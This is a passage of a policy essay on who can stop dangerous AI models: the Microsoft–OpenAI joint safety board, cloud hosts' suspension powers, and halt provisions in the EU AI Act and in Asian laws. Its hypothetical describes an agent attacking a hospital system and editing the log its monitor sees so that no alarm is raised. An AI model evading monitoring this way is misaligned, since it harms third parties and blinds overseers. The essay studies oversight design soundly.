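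Those criticisms are fair, but a clear promise can fail too. Anthropic replaced its earlier, precise commitment before it had to pause. A company with a vague policy can still act. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company stopped general releases of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. But that decision concerned new models, and outsiders had no threshold they could have used to predict it.

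A trigger can cover a broad range of possible dangers and still require a specific response. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its research systems, monitors look for many kinds of suspicious behavior, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert in time, even if they are still unsure what is happening. With a similar clause in its contract, the cloud host in the hospital case could still suspend the agent on suspicion, but would have to do so if the developer had not explained the traffic within, say, half an hour of a call.

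## Microsoft and OpenAI's joint deployment safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed OpenAI's most capable models and decided whether they were safe to release. Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and cloud host, and it also built OpenAI's models into its own products. The board's history is some evidence on whether shared approval makes each partner more careful or gives each a reason to rely on the other.

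### What the board reviewed

The fullest official description of the board is in Microsoft (2023), a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies established the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required such a review. A model that met an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a Microsoft product. Staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, and included results from adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluators. By then, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

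Microsoft's description of the process does not name the board's members, give the thresholds or explain how the board reached a decision. The decision rule matters most, because either company could have stopped a release if each had a veto, but one company's members might have been unable to if a majority was enough. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), asked OpenAI for the threshold, the decision process and a chart of who could veto a release. Their letter quotes OpenAI's statement from a week earlier that a "Deployment Safety Board" would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". If this was the joint board, as the name suggests, OpenAI still treated its approval as a requirement in mid-2024.

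Both descriptions concern approval before deployment, and neither mentions a power to withdraw a model already in use. This matters because requiring prior approval reverses the volunteer's dilemma. When two companies each wait for the other to act, a model already in use keeps running, but a new model that needs approval stays unreleased. This protection fails if a company can run the model without approval, as Microsoft could.

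### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, as part of a new version of its Bing search engine, before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this but later admitted it, so the test is well established. The accounts of who objected and who knew come from participants and news reports.

A possible warning sign appeared in public at the time. On November 23, 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to the hostile ones that users of the new Bing received the following February. Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a forerunner of the new chatbot. According to Semafor, the company also said that its chat tests in India had begun in late 2020 and used earlier models. The forum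 post therefore does not prove that GPT-4 wrote the replies, although the tests may have used GPT-4 toward the end of those two years.

Microsoft's denial came in June 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some staff suspected Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported the denial and noted that the Bing release was his only specific complaint in the article. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, places Microsoft's confirmation after a New Yorker investigation published in 2026. That date must be wrong, because Warren and Trahan had already described the reversal in their letter of August 8, 2024.

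On the available evidence, Microsoft bypassed the board. Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation reports that OpenAI advised against the Indian test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft therefore could not have been relying on OpenAI's consent. A 2023 Wall Street Journal report, summarized in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, describes a similar disagreement, but that warning was about adding GPT-4 to Bing in general and may not have concerned the Indian test.

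Even in a small trial, members of the public were using an unapproved model. Microsoft might have argued that the trial was not a deployment. Its 2023 paper recommends releasing a product in stages so that the company can fix problems before more people use it, and a limited test can serve that purpose. If the board's rules allowed small trials, they needed to define how small a trial had to be and who would review the results.

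OpenAI's later conduct looks more like waiting. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from more junior staff or the leaders did not know that Microsoft had gone ahead. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors (which is separate from the joint board), heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored". If he was right, people at OpenAI knew that Microsoft had broken the agreement but did not make an issue of it. They may have had little leverage, because Microsoft alone operated Bing even though the two companies shared approval.

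### Which features the board had approved

The second dispute began inside OpenAI. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays New Yorker reporter Ronan Farrow's account that Toner requested the documentation and found that the most controversial features lacked approval.

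The two reports agree, but both may ultimately rely on Toner's account. Neither establishes whether OpenAI released the other enhancements without approval, or whether Altman knew that what he told the directors was wrong.

In this case the directors relied on Altman's word that the joint board had consented. A safety board can do harm in this way even when it does its job properly, because directors who believe experts have approved a feature may stop asking about it. Microsoft's members of the joint board presumably knew what they had approved, but the directors heard the result from the executive whose plans the joint board was reviewing. With little effort, the joint board could have informed the directors itself by sending them a written decision.

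A later disagreement was over whether a model needed the board's approval. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. A court heard her video deposition in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to AI Directory, she checked with Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, whose account differed from Altman's, and then made sure the model went through the board.

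Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. If Molo and Murati were describing the same model, they cannot both be right about the review, and Murati's sworn testimony that she arranged one is better evidence than a lawyer's contention. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid as an expert, testified that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but his opinion assumed that Molo would prove his version. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what happened to the model.

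Murati's account is the clearest example of how to stop people from relying on someone else's approval. She had been told that the lawyers had settled the question, and she could have used that as an excuse to do nothing. She checked anyway, and when the two answers conflicted, she had the board review the model. But this depended on one executive's persistence. A more reliable rule would require the person responsible for releasing any model to first get a signed decision from the board or a signed explanation of why the model was exempt.

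### Two chances to catch a danger

The main argument for joint approval is that a second reviewer may notice what the first one missed. Suppose each company, working independently, overlooks a danger 20% of the time. If either can block the release, the danger gets through only when both overlook it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

That advantage shrinks if each company checks less carefully because it trusts the other. If each then missed a danger about 45% of the time, both would miss it about 20% of the time, which is no better than one careful reviewer. The companies' errors may also coincide. Microsoft's paper describes a review based on records prepared by the companies' own teams, so a test missing from those records could mislead everyone who read them. Both companies also stood to gain from a release. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 gave it reason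 to want products released soon as well as safely.

Microsoft partly addressed this problem by conducting a second review after the joint one. This review covered the model as it would appear in a Microsoft product, with any additional filters and limits. A separate product review reduces reliance on the joint board because it can catch problems that tests of the underlying model would not reveal, such as a chatbot behaving badly in a search engine.

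Bing's launch is a reason not to expect too much from additional reviews. The two companies tested the model together, and Microsoft's specialists tested the chatbot repeatedly before the limited preview, but users still drew disturbing replies from it within weeks. Microsoft's listed safeguards include a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation, intended to stop the chatbot from drifting. The cap was a graded halt of the kind described earlier, since it ended long conversations but left the rest of the service running. As the product's operator, Microsoft could impose it without withdrawing the model.

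As in the unilateralist's curse, a second veto also makes someone more likely to block a safe model by mistake. Such a mistake does less harm before launch, when no customer depends on the model yet. But requiring both companies to agree to an emergency halt would let either one delay it. A sensible agreement would therefore require both companies' consent to launch a model but let either one suspend it. To limit the effect of mistaken halts, the suspension could be brief unless the other company agreed to extend it.

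### Who can hold back or withdraw a model after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that was a condition of some of its investment. Delaware's attorney general did not object. California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that the state had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized". That promise could influence how OpenAI's directors use their powers, but it doesn't give Microsoft a vote on releases.

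In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that oversees how the company develops and deploys models. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders may reject the internal advisory group's recommendations, subject to that committee's oversight. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was joining its board and would help with the committee's work. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* covers how that company decides on releases.

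It is unclear from these separate procedures whether the joint board still has to approve a model. Microsoft already had its own product review while the joint board was operating, so a separate review does not necessarily mean the shared one was replaced. It is easier to establish what each company can physically do than what the partnership now permits.

| Stage | OpenAI | Microsoft | Joint board, as described in 2023 |
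|---|---|---|---|
| Before Microsoft receives a model | Can decline to supply it | Can decline to offer it | Reviews a model that meets a threshold |
| Microsoft has the model but has not launched a product | Can object, but the India test suggests that this may not be enough | Can delay the product after its own review | Reviews the deployment if the model meets a threshold |
| Customers are using the model on a service Microsoft runs | Can ask Microsoft to withdraw it | Can switch off the service | Described only as reviewing models before deployment |

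Microsoft is therefore able to withdraw an OpenAI model from any service it operates. The contract determines whether it has the authority to do so over OpenAI's objection, and whether OpenAI can compel it to withdraw one. The two companies could settle both points in one clause that states who may order a withdrawal and how quickly the other company must carry it out. Unless they also decide whether the clause covers a test with a few users, the dispute over India could recur.

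Anthropic's dealings with its cloud hosts offer a partial comparison. AWS revoked access to Fable 5 at Anthropic's request in June 2026, but Anthropic made the request because of a government order, so this is weak evidence of what AWS would have done without one. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS itself, so it needs less help from its host there. Specifying in a contract who runs a service may therefore be a more effective way to settle who can stop it than setting up a joint committee.

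A joint board would also be harder to set up for Claude, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it. One board with every host on it would let a single cloud company block a rival's product. Separate boards would avoid that, but a host that refused a model on safety grounds would lose sales to the hosts that approved it. Each host would then have a reason to approve whatever the others had approved.

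## Whether cloud hosts should have a legal duty to halt dangerous workloads

As a member of the joint board, Microsoft could read OpenAI's test results before a model went on sale. Cloud hosts usually know much less about workloads, the jobs customers run on the hosts' machines. A law could still require hosts to halt dangerous workloads. Whether it would help depends on what a host can find out and who else might be expected to act.

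### What a host can see

Cloud hosts often know little about who their customers are. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the industry what information hosts collect before opening an account. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports that hosts collected no uniform set of data, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Some customers buy through resellers, which may not track identity at all.

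Because hosts bill by use, they know how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and constantly exchanging data, while the load from a model that serves users rises and falls with demand. A host may therefore be able to tell training from ordinary use, but neither pattern shows what the model is for. A burst of connections to unfamiliar addresses might be an attack, or a security test that the target has paid for.

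When a customer rents machines and runs its own software, the host normally cannot see the prompts, the model's weights or the purpose of the work. Hosts promise not to look at customers' data, and some chips can keep data encrypted even while they process it. A host that sells access to a model through its own service, as Amazon does with Bedrock, can scan prompts for abuse because they pass through software it runs. When a developer owns its data center, there is no separate host.

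### What hosts may do now

Amazon's standard terms let it suspend a customer immediately if it decides that the customer's use threatens anyone's security, including that of non-customers. Under Google Cloud's standard terms in 2025, Google would ask a customer that broke the acceptable use policy to correct the violation, and could suspend the service if the customer had not done so within 24 hours. Google could act immediately to protect its own service or other customers, to deal with suspected unauthorized access to the service, or to comply with the law. Google might therefore have had to wait a day if an agent on its machines attacked a hospital that was not a Google customer. Both companies' terms allowed them to suspend service but did not require them to.

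Hosts have used such rights in two well-known suspensions. Both required the host to judge what a customer was doing, though neither involved a runaway AI system.

Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In a letter on January 9, Amazon cited 98 public posts encouraging violence that it had reported to Parler over several weeks, and concluded that Parler could not moderate its content adequately. Parler went offline just over a day later. It sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, noting that Parler had not denied breaking the terms. Parler returned with another host after about five weeks offline.

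Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25, 50 days after the article, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Smith said the reviewers had not read the customer's data but had relied on Microsoft's own business records, which included evidence of the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere before the suspension.

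In both cases the host could disconnect the customer quickly but took weeks to decide. Amazon had been reporting posts to Parler since mid-November. Other people could also see the evidence that mattered or had revealed it, which suggests that a host can judge a customer's conduct without searching its data if somebody else supplies the facts. Relying on others for the facts would be risky when an agent might finish an attack in an hour.

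### Attempts to write a duty

California came closest to requiring hosts to be able to halt AI models. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. For most covered models, that meant more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million. A cluster of the minimum size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

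The operator would have had to identify such a customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources the customer used to train or run models. The bill did not specify when the operator had to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

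The federal government concentrated on identifying customers. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that US cloud hosts verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The proposal was a response to attackers who rented American servers and quickly moved to new ones. When BIS asked for comments on the idea in 2021, some respondents doubted that identity checks would stop these attackers, who they said were skilled enough to evade them.

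The proposal included a kind of halt, but it was aimed at resellers. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a host would have had to take steps to close the account of a foreign reseller that failed to guard against malicious use. It would have had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew, or should have known, that the reseller had not fixed the problems. That is far too long for stopping an attack, though it may be reasonable for ending a business relationship. The proposal would also have let the commerce secretary order hosts to restrict certain foreign accounts.

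ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) objected that the government had published little evidence of the threat or of how the rule would reduce it. The think tank also warned that foreign customers might suspect the US government of interfering with their use of American clouds. The proposal rested on two executive orders and then lost part of that legal basis. President Biden had issued the order behind the reports on AI training, and the Trump administration revoked his mandatory AI requirements on January 20, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order behind the identity checks came from Trump's first term, but the rule appears to have gone no further. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed and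 not enacted.

Identity checks returned through export controls. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore use one in a data center in another country. In January 2026 BIS required applicants for certain chip licenses to show that the buyer would screen its remote users. A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026, to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using data centers in third countries, according to BIS (2026).

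The November rule requires a license to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centers that are linked to work as one are counted together.

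Data centers must know who ultimately owns their customers and add up how much computing power those customers use. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as calling for "robust due diligence on their customers". A data center that was already providing such a service has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". That could end a customer's access because of who owns the customer, regardless of what its workload is doing.

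| Measure | Status | What the host must know | What the host must do | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, cluster provisions | Vetoed in September 2024 | Identity, business purpose and whether the customer plans to train a covered model | Keep records and be able to shut down the customer's models | Capability only |
| Customer-identification rule | Proposed in January 2024, not enacted | Identity of foreign customers and their large training runs | Verify, keep records and report | Closing negligent resellers' accounts |
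| Remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | Customers' ownership and total computing power | Check customers and get a license where required | Possible loss of service without a license |

None of these measures would have required a host to stop a workload because it was causing harm. They would mostly have helped hosts learn who their customers are, but a host deciding on an emergency halt needs to know what the workload is doing. The thresholds would also miss many agents. The delivery company in the earlier example, whose agent broke into a hospital group's ordering system, might rent a single small server. Neither SB 1047 nor the November rule would require the host to know anything about that company.

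### Reasons for and against a duty

One reason to place a duty on hosts is that there are few large ones. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google accounted for a little over 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. It would be far easier for regulators to inspect three companies and keep emergency contacts for them than to do the same for thousands of deployers. This concentration helps less when an agent copies itself to a small host abroad or a developer runs its own data centers.

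Hosts can also act when a developer will not or cannot. If an agent has taken over the developer's credentials, or the developer has licensed its model to a firm that runs it on leased machines, the host may be the only company able to stop the model. A host can disconnect one server without understanding the model on it. It may also notice something the developer has missed.

The main difficulty is that hosts would often halt harmless workloads. Suppose a host runs a million workloads, ten of which are dangerous. An automated detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless workloads. It would flag about 1,000 harmless workloads along with the nine dangerous ones, so if the host halted everything flagged, over 99% of its halts would be mistakes. Some might take down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Staff could check each alert first, but that takes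 time, and they would have the same limited view of the customer's system as the detector.

A host could identify dangerous workloads more accurately by inspecting prompts, files and code, but customers would lose the secrecy they pay for. Hospitals, banks and governments store sensitive data on rented machines partly because hosts promise not to look at it. BIS reported that some respondents to its 2021 request for comments warned that the threat of account restrictions would lose American hosts business, because foreign customers might move to companies based in other countries. The duty would then not cover those customers' workloads.

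Hosts also have commercial interests in their customers. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, and Google both sells Claude and competes with it. A host might hesitate to cut off a developer it partly owns, or be quick to find danger in a rival's model. In June 2026, Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5 to both Anthropic and the government, which is some evidence that investors don't always keep quiet. There are no reports, however, that Amazon suspended the model itself. A legal duty would discourage hesitation, but it would also give a host a respectable reason to interrupt a competitor.

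### Three designs for a duty

The effect of a duty depends on who has to make the decision. Suppose the delivery company's agent starts attacking the hospital from a rented server at 2:00 a.m. The host's security staff notice the traffic at 2:10, and the ordering system fails at 3:00. The delivery company's staff are asleep, and the developer's monitor raises no alarm because it receives only the log that the agent edited.

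The law could require the host to act on its own judgment and suspend any workload that it reasonably believes is causing serious harm. That could work in this case, because only the host has the evidence and it has 50 minutes to act. But the traffic might be an authorized test, and a cautious employee could spend those minutes trying to reach the customer. A vague duty could also cause delay when the developer has seen a warning too. The developer could expect the host to act because the law requires it to, while the host expects the developer to act because the developer understands the model.

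A penalty for inaction would ease this volunteer's dilemma by making the host more willing to act. But it would also encourage needless halts if the host were penalized for missed attacks and not for mistaken suspensions.

Alternatively, the law could require the host to **act on notice**, suspending a workload within, say, 15 minutes of a notice from its developer or a regulator. The host would delay less because it would have a specific instruction and a deadline, and would not need to judge the model. This duty would have helped little at 2:10, when nobody outside the host knew about the attack. If the hospital reported the failure to a regulator and the regulator sent a notice at 4:00, the agent would have been running for more than two hours before the host had to stop it.

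If either the developer or the regulator may send a notice, each could wait for the other to do it, so the law would need to specify who sends it in which circumstances. The host would have to verify every notice, or an impostor could use the system to shut down somebody's business. Notices are easiest to follow when they identify a customer. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (November 2026) reported that data center operators in Malaysia were receiving advice not to host or serve seven named companies. They could follow it by checking their customer lists. A notice about an agent, however, would have to identify the right server among thousands, and the developer may not know which one.

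The least demanding duty would require hosts only to maintain and test the means of halting a workload, as SB 1047 would have done for large clusters. Perez proposes a duty to maintain this capacity at every site where someone can halt an agent, along with a separate emergency power to order halts at the infrastructure level. Maintaining the capacity does not threaten customers' secrecy and causes few needless interruptions, apart from any during tests. Regular tests are worthwhile, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September. But the duty would remove only one technical reason for failing to halt. At 2:10 the host's staff would have had a working switch but no obligation to use it, so they could still have waited.

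The notice design does most to reduce waiting when somebody outside the host knows about the danger, but it depends on the capacity duty. For cases where only the host knows, lawmakers could turn the half-hour contract clause suggested earlier into a narrow legal duty. It would apply to what hosts can see without reading customers' data, such as an apparent attack coming from their own machines. In the example, the host would call the customer and, if it could identify one, the developer at 2:10. If nobody explained the traffic by 2:40, the host would have to suspend the server rather than keep waiting for a reply, 20 minutes before the ordering system failed.

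A legal duty to halt dangerous workloads would work better if hosts did not have to compensate customers for short suspensions made in good faith. Without that protection, a host might delay a suspension to avoid a lawsuit. The protection should be weaker for long suspensions, particularly when the host suspends a competitor's model. A host could be required to justify any suspension longer than a few hours to a regulator, which would need staff on duty at night to hear the case.

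## How AI statutes divide the decision to stop a model

Existing AI statutes divide the decision to stop a model among the companies that build and use it and the officials who supervise those companies. None yet requires a cloud host to halt a dangerous workload. The European Union's AI Act divides the decision in the most detail. It gives several parties a duty to act when a system becomes dangerous, but mostly leaves open which of them should act first.

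### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses the system in its work. The Act treats a system separately from the model inside it, so the two may have different providers. The Act applies to providers that supply the EU market wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

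Suppose a private ambulance company uses software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a use the Act lists as high-risk. A software firm sells the product under its own name and builds it on a developer's hosted model. After an update, the software starts ranking some heart attacks as minor complaints. Most of the rules that would govern this case do not apply yet, but they show how the Act is meant to work.

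### From the stop button to the regulator

Article 14 requires the software firm to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. The ambulance company chooses these people, who might be its control-room shift managers. Article 14 does not oblige them to press the button, and no public authority may press it for them. The Act does not define a safe state, which here would have to mean that dispatchers take over the ranking without losing any waiting calls.

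Under Article 26(5), the ambulance company must suspend its use of the software if it has reason to think the software may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the software firm or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It needs nobody's permission and does not have to prove what went wrong. But Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover the danger. The suspension also protects only this company's callers, while other ambulance services keep using the same software.

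The provider decides whether to stop a system for everyone. If it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, "as appropriate". The provider chooses among these measures, at least at first, so it could leave the system running while it writes a repair.

If the companies do too little, the market surveillance authority can intervene. Under Article 79, the authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach of the Act, gives the company responsible at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to do so, the authority must restrict or withdraw the system itself. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority must require the company to remove the risk and may set a deadline. These powers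 cover systems already in use because the Act defines a recall to include disabling them. But 15 working days is three weeks, which is far too long for a service that is misjudging heart attacks.

The regulator in charge depends partly on who trained the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the European Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If the software firm had trained its own model, a national authority that suspected a breach could only ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. The national authority would still supervise the ambulance company, so it could enforce the company's duty to suspend its use of the software while the AI Office decided whether to stop the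 software for everyone else.

### Who must be told, and when

After a serious incident, the ambulance company must also immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report to the authority within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

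Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which parties hear of a danger, but not the order in which they must act. Article 79 is a partial exception, because the authority imposes its own restrictions only after the company has had a chance to act. Under the Act, nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

Still, the Act's duties ease the volunteer's dilemma. The ambulance company has to suspend its use of the system even if it expects the software firm to disable it, and the firm's duty continues even if one customer has already stopped. But each company's duty begins only when that company has reason to see a problem, so a company that relies on others to find faults may never look closely enough to trigger its own duty.

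### The power over general-purpose models

The Act applies different rules to the developer of the hosted model, because it classes a model with many possible uses as "general-purpose". Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is binding in practice, since ignoring it can lead to a fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is unlikely to request the withdrawal of a popular model just because one product built on it misranks emergency calls. The power is better suited to a danger that arises wherever people use the model.

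The Act's panel of independent scientists may alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel cannot force a developer to give it access or force the Commission to act. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks to society are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are unacceptable.

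### When the provider's duties move

The provider's duties can move to a different company under Article 25. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially or changes its purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system.

If the ambulance company bought a general office assistant and used it to rank emergency calls, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to correct or disable it. The company could stop its own use by disconnecting from the assistant, but it could not inspect the model, repair it or find out whether other customers had the same fault. The original provider might be able to do all three. Perez concludes that the duty can move to the party less able to stop the system.

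The original provider must still cooperate with the new one and give it information and reasonable technical access, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. These duties are mainly meant to help the new provider show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model keeps its separate duties for that model.

The transfer is reasonable because a company that puts a product to a dangerous new use should answer for that choice. But it need not be the only party obliged to fix or disable the system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organization, recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. By that standard, the ambulance company would answer for using the assistant to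 rank calls, and the original provider would have to help stop the assistant. The Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access. They could use the same contract to settle who must stop what, and how fast, though the Act does not require this.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act, including ranking emergency calls, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that most of the Act's other rules took effect on August 2, 2026.

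| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 14, stop function | Not yet applicable |
| Article 20, provider's corrective action | Not yet applicable |
| Article 25, transfer of the provider's duties | Not yet applicable |
| Article 26(5), deployer's duty to suspend | Not yet applicable |
| Article 73, incident reports | Applicable, but covers only high-risk systems |
| Article 79, action against a dangerous system that breaks the rules | Applicable, but many of the rules are not |
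| Article 82, action against a dangerous system that follows the rules | Applicable, but covers only high-risk systems |
| Article 93, power over general-purpose models | Applicable |

The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so Articles 73 and 82 probably have little practical effect yet. If the ambulance software failed today, the Act would not require anyone to switch it off. A regulator would struggle to use Article 79, because the software would not be breaking any high-risk requirement. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) also points out that enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authorities. Even after December 2027, a system of a type already on the market may stay in use without the new duties unless its design changes significantly.

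Since December 2, 2026, regulators have had a new ground for halting an AI system, because the Act now bans systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The AI Office alone enforces the Act for AI built into very large online platforms, so if the Grok episode happened again on X, the office could enforce this ban and order the system's withdrawal.

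### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Laws in force in these three countries let officials order a halt, but they differ on who gives the order and what must happen first.

| Law | Who may order a halt | Trigger | Against whom | Who must act without an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The competent state agency | A serious incident | Those responsible for the system | Developers and providers |
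| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Developers, providers and users | Nobody |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The minister of science and ICT | A breach found by an investigation | The company supplying the AI or a service that uses it | Nobody |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The relevant regulators | Refusal to correct a breach, or serious circumstances | The company providing the service | The company, if it discovers illegal content |
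| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Cybersecurity and other regulators | The same | The company providing the service | The company, if it discovers a major security threat |

Perez thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more completely than any other national law he examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, while deployers and users must report the incident and help. The state agency may order a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the companies to fail. But the law does not settle whether the developer or the provider should go first, and either might prefer a repair to a suspension. The agency also generally has to wait for an incident, except with systems that were already running when the law took effect. During a transition period of 12 to 18 months, officials can suspend such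 a system if they determine that it could cause serious harm.

South Korea's older act contains a power better suited to emergencies. Any agency head may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company could receive a valid request that it has no means of carrying out. The newer act, in force since January 2026, funds research into building the function. It also lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

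The Chinese rules mainly target services and their content. Under the 2023 measures, regulators generally issue warnings and orders to correct a problem before they suspend a service, though they can move faster in serious circumstances. The 2026 measures cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. A company that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records, but the company itself decides whether a threat is major. The duty to keep records is unusual, and it is valuable because investigators may need them to work out what happened and whether the service can safely restart.

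### What state agencies can do with a report

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' reports, can pass them to other parts of government, and publishes an anonymized summary each year. From January 2027, New York's reports will go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will also report annually. Both states can seek a civil penalty from a developer that fails to report.

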